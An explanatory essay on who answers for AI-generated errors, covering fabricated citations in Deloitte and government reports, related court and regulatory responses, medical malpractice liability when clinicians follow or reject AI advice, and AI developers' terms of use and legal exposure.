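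If a sentence stays the same when its source is replaced with one on another subject, it probably never depended on the original source. Rudge called the citations of his colleagues' work "tokens of legitimacy". Deloitte may therefore be right that the corrections did not affect its recommendations, but partly because the research had never supported them. Readers of those passages were relying on Deloitte's opinion, presented as if scholars had backed it.

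Deloitte's report cited an article by the welfare lawyer Terry Carney, under a false title, to support a recommendation on how to redesign the system. A journalist pointed out that the article argued against overly rigid conditions on welfare, which is arguably close to the opposite of what Deloitte cited it for. Deloitte corrected the title, called the conflict "largely academic" and kept the recommendation. It said a more flexible IT system could make room for individual cases. This is a reasonable argument, but not one Carney made.

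Rudge considered the invented quotation more serious than the invented books, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. The false quotation said officials must have evidence that a debt is owed. That was close to what the court had declared, so it may not have misled anyone about the law. This was luck, as it was for the Mississippi lawyer whose legal points happened to be right.

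No one outside Deloitte and the department tested Deloitte's claim. Deloitte called its second check an "independent review", although its own chief risk officer directed it. Department staff checked the references one by one, but their notes mostly concern whether each source exists and has the right title, date and link. They flagged a speech attributed to a "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", apparently a blend of a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes. The department was also an interested party, because its own system was the subject of the report and it had already begun acting on the recommendations.

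Deloitte supplied a corrected report on 26 September. In its covering letter, it mentioned a new note about the approved use of AI to analyse code, but no note about the tools that had produced the false citations. Another corrected version replaced that report in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page.

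### Consequences without names

By December 2025 the partner responsible for the report was leaving Deloitte, according to an Australian Financial Review article reposted by amediadragon as *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The article does not name the partner. Natalie James, head of the employment department, told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff but did not know how many. The Finance Department was still investigating whether the firm had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers, and had asked every agency that hired Deloitte in the past year about any concerns. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, objected that "removing one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture.

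Judges name the lawyers they sanction and publish their reasons. In this case a contract governed the main penalty, and Deloitte could tell the Associated Press that it had resolved the matter "directly with the client". The public learned who had paid and how much, but not who had pasted the citations into a chatbot or who was supposed to have checked them. Much of what the public learned came from emails released under freedom of information law. The officials who had accepted the report had to explain themselves to the Senate, but all the reported penalties fell on Deloitte's side.

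Within months, Deloitte faced a similar controversy in Canada over its nearly C$1.6 million plan for staffing the health service in Newfoundland and Labrador. In November 2025 The Independent, a local news outlet, found that at least four of the plan's citations did not exist. An emeritus professor listed as a co-author of one article called it entirely fabricated, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*. The province's premier, Tony Wakeham, demanded accountability from Deloitte. The firm acknowledged the errors but stood by the plan. The health department also stood by it, arguing that its lasting value was a forecasting model that the citations did not affect.

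Chris Bruce, a resident, complained to the provincial body that regulates accountants. It opened an investigation but concluded in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction (Brake, 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). The regulator oversees Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, but the government had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a separate consulting company, and no accountant it regulates had worked on the plan. Bruce objected that the report's cover carried only the name "Deloitte", which let the consultants benefit from the accountants' reputation without having to meet their standards.

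This gap in accountability exists because management consultants have no regulator. They don't need a licence, so they don't risk losing the right to practise if they invent sources, as a lawyer does. It differs from the gap that philosophers discuss, because nothing suggests that the people who wrote the plan lacked control over it or could not have looked up the references.

The department's ability to hold Deloitte to account was also in some doubt. Brake obtained internal emails about the government's first response to the story. According to a note under one draft statement, the health minister, her deputy and "Deloitte" had approved it. Deloitte then asked for a small edit. The minister disliked the result and wrote her own statement. The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm when the firm would finish reviewing the citations. Even so, a client that clears its public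 criticism with a contractor is letting the contractor help explain an error the client should be questioning it about. In Australia, Deloitte sent its draft press statement to the department for approval, but an official declined to approve it.

### Formatting, editing and human error

Governments also make these mistakes without consultants. In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist, and one researcher confirmed that she had not written the paper attributed to her. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and the government posted a corrected version while defending the report's substance.

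ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had a similar problem with its reports on the attacks that European organisations face. Researchers in Germany found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were faulty. ENISA blamed human error and said it had used AI only for minor editing.

South Africa's government went further in April 2026, when its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy after the news site News24 found that at least six of the draft's 67 sources were fictitious. He said the most likely cause was AI-generated citations that nobody had verified, and promised consequences for the officials who had drafted and checked the text. Withdrawing a draft is easier than withdrawing a finished report, because nobody has relied on it yet. But Malatsi also treated the false sources as damaging the policy itself, which the other governments had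 refused to do.

The explanations in these cases move the blame in different directions.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Where it moves the blame | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting problem | White House; Deloitte's first statement in Australia | To a clerical step, and so to nobody in particular | Formatting a real reference does not create a new study |
| AI used only for editing | ENISA; Deloitte's letter to the Finance Department | To the software | Someone chose the tool and accepted what it produced |
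| Human error | ENISA; Deloitte's internal review | To individual members of staff | Managers decide how much checking staff have time to do |
| Contractor's mistake | Australian and Newfoundland governments | To the supplier | Officials accepted and published the report |
| Failure to verify | South Africa's minister | To those who drafted and checked the text | Others approved the draft for publication |

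The "human error" finding in Deloitte's case comes from an unnamed source in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). It is partly right, since a person could have looked up every reference. But it is also the explanation one would expect a firm that sells advice on AI to prefer, because blaming a few employees instead of the tool avoids casting doubt on that product line or the firm's procedures.

Calling the problem one of formatting or editing also implies that people did the thinking and AI changed only the presentation, so the conclusions must be sound. This could be true in some cases, since a tool told to tidy a list of real references can corrupt them even though the text rests on sources that somebody had read. An organisation could prove this by producing the list as it stood before the tool changed it. Deloitte told the Finance Department that it had given its tool a complete source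 list along with the draft citations. Publishing that list would have settled much of the argument over its report.

The strongest of these explanations is that the contractor is to blame, because it wrote the text and charged for its expertise. A department cannot repeat all the work it has paid for, but it can look up a sample of the references in an afternoon. It also has a stronger duty to do so than an ordinary customer has, because it will use the report to make decisions about other people.

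### When a court reviews the evidence for a policy

Invented sources came up in *Hennepin County v. HHS* (2026), a lawsuit over a policy already in force, so a judge could act on them. The case concerned the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which the US Congress has funded since 2010. Under the program's rules, 75% of the grant money goes to repeating programs that have "been proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and 25% goes to testing new ideas. Congress provided $101 million for the program for 2026, and a separate $35 million for education that promotes abstinence.

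On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published notices inviting applications for new grants. Applicants had to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body functions when healthy. They also had to avoid "normalizing" sexual activity among minors. HHS cancelled existing grants that did not fit this policy. Two local governments and two non-profit groups sued in July.

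The notices cited seven articles in support of body literacy. The plaintiffs reported in a sworn declaration that they could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be completely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles published in different journals. Judge Christopher Cooper quoted these findings in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) and called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not determine whether anyone at HHS had used AI.

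American courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Judges examine whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem and gave a reasonable explanation that fits the evidence. They may not reject a policy merely for being unwise. Cooper found that HHS had probably failed this test in several ways. HHS's terms were so vague that grant holders could not tell what they were allowed to teach. It offered no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere, although the plaintiffs had submitted evidence that programs teaching only abstinence generally don't work. It also ignored evidence that contradicted its warnings about birth control and later infertility.

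The false citations take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion, and the outcome would probably have been the same without them. HHS had acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, and the plaintiffs presented unrebutted evidence that no existing pregnancy prevention program centred on it, so no such program could have been proven effective. Seven genuine articles would not have solved that problem unless they had evaluated such a program. The false citations did leave the notices without the little support they had claimed, and they made it harder to believe that HHS had studied the evidence before deciding.

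On 19 August Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from carrying out the policy until the case is over. The preliminary injunction is based on his view that the plaintiffs are likely to win, and the final ruling could go the other way. Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants, as the plaintiffs had wanted, so HealthDay's headline, *Community health grants spared for now* (2026), overstates the ruling. He was unsure whether that power belonged to his court or to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. K-12 Dive reports that HHS had terminated nearly all of the existing grants. In September the two sides were arguing over a request to hold the funds, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

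Cooper criticised HHS as an institution without identifying who wrote the notices or added the articles. The law did not require those names, because judges must examine the agency's action, not the conduct of individual officials. The sanctions on lawyers worked in almost the opposite way. Failla's order in *Flycatcher* identified the person at fault but left an apparently innocent client with the loss. Cooper's order stops the policy from doing further harm while the case continues, which is probably worth more than a fine to the people who depend on the policy.

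Few false citations in government documents will reach a judge in this way. The plaintiffs had lost grants or could not apply for new ones, so they had a reason to check the footnotes and a right to sue. The law also requires a final decision with legal consequences, and HHS argued unsuccessfully that its notices were not final. A report that only gives advice, such as Deloitte's or the MAHA commission's, would probably not qualify. A court could not step in until an agency acted on the advice, and by then several documents might separate the agency's decision from the invented source.

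### A police chief loses his post

Senior officials seldom lose their jobs over errors of this kind, but one did in Britain in January 2026. West Midlands Police had advised a local safety committee on whether to admit supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham, and the committee barred them. The evidence in the police advice included an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

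The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that his force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from an internet search. He later wrote to the committee to correct this, having learned that the mistake came from Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. On 14 January the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she had lost confidence in him. Only the region's elected police and crime commissioner had the power to dismiss him, but Guildford retired two days later.

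Guildford lost his post over more than a hallucination. Mahmood was responding to a report by the police inspectorate, which found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban and had exaggerated the danger posed by the visiting fans. On that account, the invented match got through because it suited a conclusion the force had already reached. Guildford had also given Parliament wrong information about where the match came from, and, as in *Mata*, the explanation did as much damage as the error. He may well have believed what he told the committee. But he had defended the advice there in person, which nobody had to do for the MAHA report's footnotes, so he was the obvious person to blame when his answers turned out to be false.

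## Who is liable when a clinician follows or rejects wrong AI advice?

A patient injured by bad medical advice can sue for compensation, which few readers of a bad government report can do, but may find it hard to win. A doctor's wrong decision may be lawful, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing has almost certainly broken a rule. Doctors are liable under malpractice law for unreasonable decisions, and a reasonable doctor will sometimes accept a wrong AI recommendation or reject a right one.

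Most American doctors now have a stake in how courts treat decisions to follow or reject AI advice. In the American Medical Association's annual survey, reported in *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), 81% of physicians said they used AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, most often to summarise research or write up care. Respondents ranked clear liability rules first among regulatory steps that would help them trust the tools.

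### What a patient has to prove

A malpractice claim has four elements: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached it by falling below the standard of care, the breach caused an injury, and the patient suffered harm as a result. The patient must show that each is more likely true than not.

AI hardly affects the first element for the treating doctor, who owes the patient a duty with or without software. The software company's duty is less certain, because the company has never met the patient and may not count as a health care provider.

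Breach is harder to determine. American courts mostly compare a doctor with competent colleagues in the same specialty, but for many AI tools those colleagues have no settled practice on when to trust the output. English courts start from *Bolam* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that *Bolitho* allows a judge to find that a whole profession's custom is out of date. A doctor who ignores a much better tool could therefore one day be found negligent even if most colleagues ignore it too.

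To prove causation, the patient must show that proper care would probably have prevented the injury. AI adds a step because the doctor might have made the same decision without the recommendation. It may also be hard to establish what the doctor saw on the screen if the vendor has since updated the software.

A malpractice claim requires harm, so many clinical errors never reach court. A patient has no claim over a dangerous recommendation that a nurse caught in time, although a judge can fine a lawyer for a fake citation that fooled nobody. Malpractice lawsuits therefore provide little evidence about near misses.

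### Four combinations of advice and response

The doctor's exposure depends on the treatment the patient received, and only indirectly on whether the AI was right.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Little exposure, since the patient usually has no injury to sue over | Some exposure if the patient is harmed, but usually a good defence if the doctor's own choice was accepted practice |
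| **Advice is wrong** | The most exposure, especially if the advice departed from accepted practice | Little exposure, provided that the doctor's own choice was sound |

Suppose a tool recommends an unusual drug over the standard one. Under current American law, a doctor who prescribes the standard drug is generally safe, even if the unusual one would have worked better. A doctor who prescribes the unusual drug and injures the patient will probably be liable, and the software's recommendation is no excuse. Doctors are therefore safest if they accept AI advice only when it confirms what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the value of a tool that is sometimes better than standard practice.

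As specialties come to rely on particular tools, rejecting correct advice will become riskier and accepting wrong advice will become easier to defend. Berz argues that an English doctor should have to justify rejecting a tool's recommendation only if regulators have approved the tool and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance on treatment in England, has endorsed it. The tool must also suit the patient, and the doctor must be able to find out, in clinical terms, why it made the recommendation. If all these conditions are met, vague unease would not be a good enough reason to ignore the recommendation.

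Doctors do not know at the time whether AI advice is right, and the cases that reach court give a misleading picture of how often it is. Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a group where 1% have cancer. Among 1,000 women, it would correctly flag nine of the ten with cancer and wrongly flag about 89 others, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. If an AI tool had the same accuracy, a doctor who doubted any one flag would usually be correct. But the 89 healthy women would have no reason to sue, so a jury would hear only the case of a woman whose cancer the tool had correctly flagged.

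Doctors can protect themselves by ordering another test whenever the software raises an alarm, and this is often good medicine. But *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports researchers' concern that fear of lawsuits will lead to unnecessary scans, which cost money and make patients anxious.

### One wrong dose, several defendants

In a hypothetical case, a woman recovering from hip surgery needs a blood thinner. The hospital's prescribing tool, which a vendor built on a language model, reads her record and recommends the usual dose, relying on a three-week-old kidney test. Her kidneys have since deteriorated and clear the drug more slowly, so she needs a smaller dose. The doctor accepts the recommendation, and she has a brain bleed. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has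 warned about this kind of error, in which a tool may give plausible advice based on incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to verify.

The doctor is the obvious first defendant. A competent doctor would check the patient's kidney function before prescribing such a drug, so if the new result was in the patient's record, the doctor fairly clearly breached the duty of care. The claim is weaker if the laboratory had not yet entered the result, or if the hospital had assured its staff that the tool always used the latest result.

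She must also prove that the wrong dose caused the bleed, because some patients bleed on the correct dose. Suppose 2 in 100 such patients bleed on the correct dose and 5 in 100 on the wrong one. The wrong dose then causes three of every five bleeds among patients who receive it, so it probably caused hers. If only 3 in 100 bleed on the wrong dose, it causes one in three of their bleeds, and she could lose even though the doctor was careless. On this reasoning, the error must more than double the risk. Berz notes that an English court considered such a test in a case about contraceptive pills, but that judges are reluctant to accept population statistics as proof about one person.

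The hospital must pay for the negligence of the doctor, and of any pharmacist or nurse who carelessly let the dose through, if they are employees. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, in which case the patient generally has to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. The hospital could also be liable for its own negligence if it connected the tool to an outdated source of test results, or if other doctors had complained about old results and nobody had acted.

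The vendor designed a tool that did not check the date of a test before using the result. An expert could explain this specific flaw to a jury, which makes it a better basis for a claim than an unexplained wrong answer. The vendor will probably reply that its contract left the final decision to the doctor. Whether she could also sue the vendor for selling a defective product depends partly on whether the court regards software as a product.

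Her weakest claim is against the developer of the language model. The model may have calculated the dose correctly from the number it received, and the developer may not have known about the hospital's tool.

An injured patient can still be compensated when several parties contributed to her injury. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) points out that more than one party can be liable for the same injury, and that a court may divide the damages among them or let one who has paid recover part of the money from the rest. But the patient must first prove a case against at least one of them, and each has an incentive to blame the others.

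### What courts have decided so far

In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases for decisions that could indicate how such claims will fare. They found 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside health care. The medical cases fell into three groups.

In the first group, patients sued over software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, a drug-ordering program's confusing screen led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. The court allowed the claim. In the second group, a doctor or technician consulted software before making a decision about a patient, as in the blood-thinner case. The third group involved software inside devices such as surgical robots and infusion pumps. In one case, an incorrectly reprogrammed pump gave a patient a fatal dose of morphine.

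Mello and Guha found that patients struggled when they could not identify a specific design defect, because they had to show how and why the software gave a wrong answer, not only that it did. This is especially hard with AI models, whose workings even experts may be unable to trace. In most American states, a patient suing a manufacturer must also show that a safer design was reasonably available. Suing the doctor avoids some of these problems, but it is difficult to prove that the doctor should have known the model was unreliable for that patient, because a model may work well for most patients and badly for a few.

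The review also found that courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software. A ruling about a badly designed software menu could therefore influence a case about a language model, even though the menu fails the same way every time and the model may not. The review covers judicial decisions, so it cannot show how often hospitals or vendors settle privately, perhaps in the cases where the patient's evidence is strongest.

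*Sampson v. HeartWise* best illustrates the second group. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to an Alabama clinic in August 2015, after his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic offered a screening program licensed from the company HeartWise. Clinic staff tested him and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal. His heart ultrasound came back normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. His mother said a nurse practitioner had told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died that October, and an autopsy found a congenital heart condition.

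His widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise. She lost without a trial, but in May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court partly reversed that result. The opinion, in Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, revived the negligence claims because the doctors had never challenged them in their request to end the case. The court did not rule on whether the doctors had been careless. Later summaries suggest it decided more about them than it did. Mello and Guha, for example, write that the case could proceed on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's result.

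The developer HeartWise had a licence that left medical decisions to doctors, which helped it against a negligence claim but did not protect it from a fraud claim about its advertising. A patient's widow accused HeartWise of misreading her husband's scans and failing to send him to a specialist. Her negligence claim failed because the licence gave those tasks to the doctors, and she had no evidence that HeartWise had entered the wrong data or that its software applied the wrong criteria. But the court revived her fraud claim, because there was substantial evidence that her husband had relied on the company's description of its program. Bettelheim's report that the developer escaped liability because of the licence is therefore only partly right.

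The widow's cardiology expert did not blame HeartWise either. He testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. On his account, the software may have worked as intended, and the mistake was using it for this patient. Checking the report for errors would not have revealed that mistake.

*عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, an article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, describes two American rulings from 2026 on newer systems. Both concern access to documents, and neither decides who was at fault. In September, a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent over the disclosure of redacted documents. Acclarent makes TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, and added AI features to it in 2021. Two patients allege that they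 suffered strokes after surgeons using TruDi injured an artery. Acclarent denies the claims, and its owner says there is no evidence linking the AI to the injuries.

In March, a federal court in Minnesota ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some of its documents about the algorithm nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used it to stop paying for rehabilitation and nursing that patients still needed. If they are right, the insurer, not a clinician, made the harmful decision.

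Given Mello and Guha's findings, these disputes over documents matter because a patient who has to explain how a system failed usually needs the company's test results and complaint records, and may lose before trial without them.

### What hospitals control, and who pays under their contracts

A hospital decides which AI tool to buy, which records the tool can read and how much time doctors have to check its advice. Hospitals already have a duty to check doctors' competence before letting them practise there. A patient's lawyer could argue that hospitals should check an AI system in the same way, by looking into its known errors, testing it on local patients and repeating the check from time to time. But judges would measure the hospital against other hospitals, which have no settled practice. Courts seem unlikely to require a hospital to supervise each recommendation as it appears.

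Giorgetti and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a clinic causes errors that look like the doctor's. The clinic introduces a system that outperforms doctors on average, for example in detecting sepsis. Since reviewing its output takes less time than a full assessment, the clinic gives each doctor more patients. The doctors soon have time only to approve what the system suggests. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, likewise warns that automation bias worsens under time pressure, and that clinicians may have to check less carefully to gain the time that the tools are supposed to save.

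The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many medical ones, but gives little detail on how to make it effective. Giorgetti and colleagues fear that the doctor will become a "liability sponge", Elish and Hwang's term, taking blame that belongs partly to the hospital or manufacturer. Their example is imaginary, but it shows that a court judging an error in a busy clinic should ask whether a competent doctor could have caught it in the time available. If not, the claim against the hospital is stronger than the claim against the doctor.

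In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello advises hospitals to monitor the riskiest tools most closely and to record which version of a model they are using. She also points out that the risk of lawsuits might give hospitals an incentive to choose a worse tool. An opaque model that performs badly may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because patients' lawyers will find it harder to prove what went wrong.

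Contracts determine who ultimately pays after a patient wins or settles. A vendor can disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of its output, or require the hospital to confirm that its doctors make every final decision. An indemnification clause obliges one side to cover the other's losses. If the hospital in the blood-thinner case had promised to indemnify the vendor, it could have to pay for the vendor's own failure to check the date of the kidney test.

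Mello and Guha recommend that the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for misuse or poor installation. They thought in 2024 that hospitals could get these terms because many vendors were competing for their business and patient data. A large hospital system may well be able to, but a small practice has less to offer. Some vendors accept the risk voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which sells a system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for injuries the system causes.

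Patients are not parties to these contracts and will seldom see them before suing. The terms can still affect patients. In *Sampson*, the court used the licence to decide which tasks HeartWise was responsible for.

### Is the burden on clinicians too great?

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a co-author argued in a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* brief that AI places an unrealistic burden on doctors. They predict that liability will depend on whom society considers at fault, according to McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025). People tend to blame the human, who appears to control the technology, so doctors will have to know without fail when to trust or overrule it. Myers calls this burden "almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). He and Patil expect it to cause hesitation, burnout and perhaps more errors. They want hospitals to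 help doctors learn when to rely on each tool, instead of judging each doctor's performance alone.

The brief is an argument rather than a study of verdicts, and the law does not in fact require perfect judgement. A doctor who gives sensible reasons for a decision should have a defence even if it turns out badly. The brief's point about hindsight is stronger. By the time of a trial, everyone knows whether the AI was right, and Bettelheim reports that mock jurors sided with the patient more often when a radiologist had missed something the AI had flagged.

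Berz argues that the doctor should remain legally responsible, because the doctor can compare the output with the patient's history, symptoms and other tests, and has a duty to act in that patient's interests. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. Berz thinks it would ordinarily be reasonable to rely on a tool that NICE has endorsed, unless the doctor used it outside its approved purpose or ignored clear signs that it was wrong. She would also give the institutions that approve a tool more of the burden of justifying it. This answers much of the *JAMA Health Forum* brief, because doctors would not have to judge for themselves whether a model was statistically sound.

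A doctor's review may not make patients safer. Medical Economics reports an argument that once AI is reliably better than doctors at a task, adding a doctor tends to make the results worse. The evidence includes a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved the results where people were better than the AI, but human checking reduced accuracy where the AI was better. If this holds in hospitals, the duty to double-check could sometimes harm patients. There would still be a reason to require a doctor to explain the treatment to the patient, but less reason to make that doctor pay whenever the system failed.

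The AMA wants to move liability away from doctors. In November 2026 it called for laws that protect doctors who use a tool as intended. Vendors would be liable for defective products, and hospitals or insurers would be liable for harmful errors by tools they require doctors to use. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the protection would also cover doctors who decline to follow a recommendation. Doctors could then be protected whether the advice was right or wrong and whether or not they followed it. The patient would have to prove a claim against a vendor or hospital, and Mello and Guha found that such claims are difficult to prove. The AMA would require AI companies to carry insurance, but that would not help a patient who cannot prove the claim.

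The AMA's voluntary framework from the previous month offers a better test. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, under the framework health care providers should assign accountability based on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the blood-thinner case, the doctor would answer for overlooking a new kidney result in the record, and the hospital would answer for connecting the tool to old results.

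Either finding would require records of what the tool recommended, which data it used and how the doctor responded. Berz argues that when these are missing, English courts could draw an adverse inference, resolving the doubt against the party that should have kept them. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. But in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a medical case, the court refused to draw an adverse inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to preserve it.

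The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Patients usually have years to sue, so a hospital that deleted its logs after seven months could meet that minimum and still leave a patient unable to show which kidney test the tool had used. Whether a court would hold the deletion against the hospital might depend on whether the logs counted as part of her medical record.

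## What do developers and regulators answer for?

A hospital can negotiate with a vendor over who pays for an error, but someone who opens a ChatGPT or Claude account has to accept the company's terms, which put most of the risk on the user. Developers still have legal duties that a contract cannot remove, but an injured person may find those duties hard to enforce. Regulators have not regulated some medical software because they assume a doctor will catch its mistakes.

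### What the terms of use ask of users

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside Europe, users should not treat ChatGPT's output as "a substitute for professional advice". They must check the output before using or sharing it, and they use it at their "sole risk". They may not use output about a person to make legal, medical or other important decisions about them, so a doctor who consulted a personal account about a patient's treatment could be breaking the contract. OpenAI caps its liability at $100 or the fees the user paid in the last 12 months, whichever is greater.

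Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users should not rely on Claude's output "without independently confirming" its accuracy. The terms cap Anthropic's liability at six months of fees or $100. Users also agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims arising from their use.

These clauses are standard in the industry. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, compared the consumer terms of six services as they stood in November 2025. All six companies declined to promise accuracy, accepted no liability for the output, and made users liable for it. The researchers object that users cannot carry out this responsibility because they control only the prompt, while the company chose the training data and adds its own instructions. The objection is stronger for medical answers than for fabricated citations, since almost anyone can look up whether a study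 exists.

Under EU law, a standard term in a consumer contract is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Pandit and colleagues think many of these terms may fail that test, though no court has ruled on their analysis. They also found that the French company Mistral barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. Such a clause may hinder the correction of errors more than a cap on damages does, because it discourages people who notice an error from telling anyone who could investigate.

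The companies' usage policies also specify when a professional must be involved. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have forbidden customers to build or offer tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Earlier wording covered the "provision of tailored advice" more generally. A commentator quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* thought OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility to users as it could. The head of OpenAI's health AI team replied that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would keep helping people understand legal and health information.

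Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about who must answer for an error. A qualified person with the authority to change a legal or medical recommendation about an individual must review it before anyone receives or acts on it, and that person "remains responsible" for its accuracy. An earlier update required review only for output that reached consumers. The current policy still does not cover internal research and drafting, or business work that does not advise on a specific individual. It probably would not cover the hip-surgery guidance, even though a false reference there could affect far more patients than one bad recommendation.

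### What the same companies tell professionals

When OpenAI (2026) launched a version of ChatGPT for hospitals in January, it promised that patients would "get to the right diagnosis and treatment sooner". It cited a study in Penda Health's clinics in which an assistant built on its models had reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. In September it connected the product to patient records, and OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that doctors rated 99.1% of responses safe. In about 39 of the 4,363 ratings, then, the doctor did not rate the response safe. These ratings record doctors' opinions of the responses and cannot show what happened to patients.

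Anthropic markets Claude to lawyers in much the same way. In May 2026 it released 12 add-ons for particular kinds of legal work (Anthropic, *Claude for the legal industry*). Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* (2026) recommends Claude for preparing litigation, reviewing contracts and monitoring regulation, and presents it as a way to speed up lawyers' most tedious work. Both companies have also sought government customers, and in August 2025 each offered its products to US federal agencies for $1.

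The advertising does not flatly contradict the terms, since a tool can be valuable on average and still need checking. Hospitals and law firms also buy under business contracts, not the consumer terms, and OpenAI tells hospitals that "clinicians stay in charge" and that its product gives citations for them to check. But OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, so a hospital that plans for the advertised time savings without allowing for the checking has taken on a duty that its staff may be unable to perform.

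### Three ways to sue a developer in the United States

A liability cap binds only the people who agreed to it. A patient whose doctor relied on a chatbot never accepted the $100 limit and can sue the developer, but each type of claim has its own difficulties.

| Claim | What it is about | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defect that made the product unsafe | Courts may not treat software, or what it writes, as a product |
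| Negligence | The developer's failure to take reasonable care | The company gave warnings, and a professional made the final decision |
| Consumer protection | Misleading claims about the product | An accurate advertisement can accompany a harmful answer |

Product liability would suit an injured patient best, because a manufacturer can be liable for some defects even if it was careful. But Mello and Guha found that American courts have been reluctant to apply it to software, which is not a tangible object. Courts have also long distinguished a physical book from the ideas in it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide what to pick and eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product.

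A chatbot's answer is like an encyclopedia entry, but the system behind it is more like a machine. A federal judge in Florida made roughly this distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit by a mother whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge let claims about the app's design proceed, but not claims about the ideas in its output. A patient who received a wrong dose would presumably have to base a claim on how the developer built the system, not just on the sentence that contained the dose.

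Even then, the patient would usually still have to show that a safer design was available. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if a model can produce any text at all, no automatic filter can block every false statement and pass every true one, so it would be unfair to blame a developer for not building such a filter. But the theorem doesn't establish a minimum error rate in practice, and Amer and colleagues insist that it excuses nobody. A patient would have a stronger case if they identified a feasible improvement that the developer left out, especially one that a competitor already offers.

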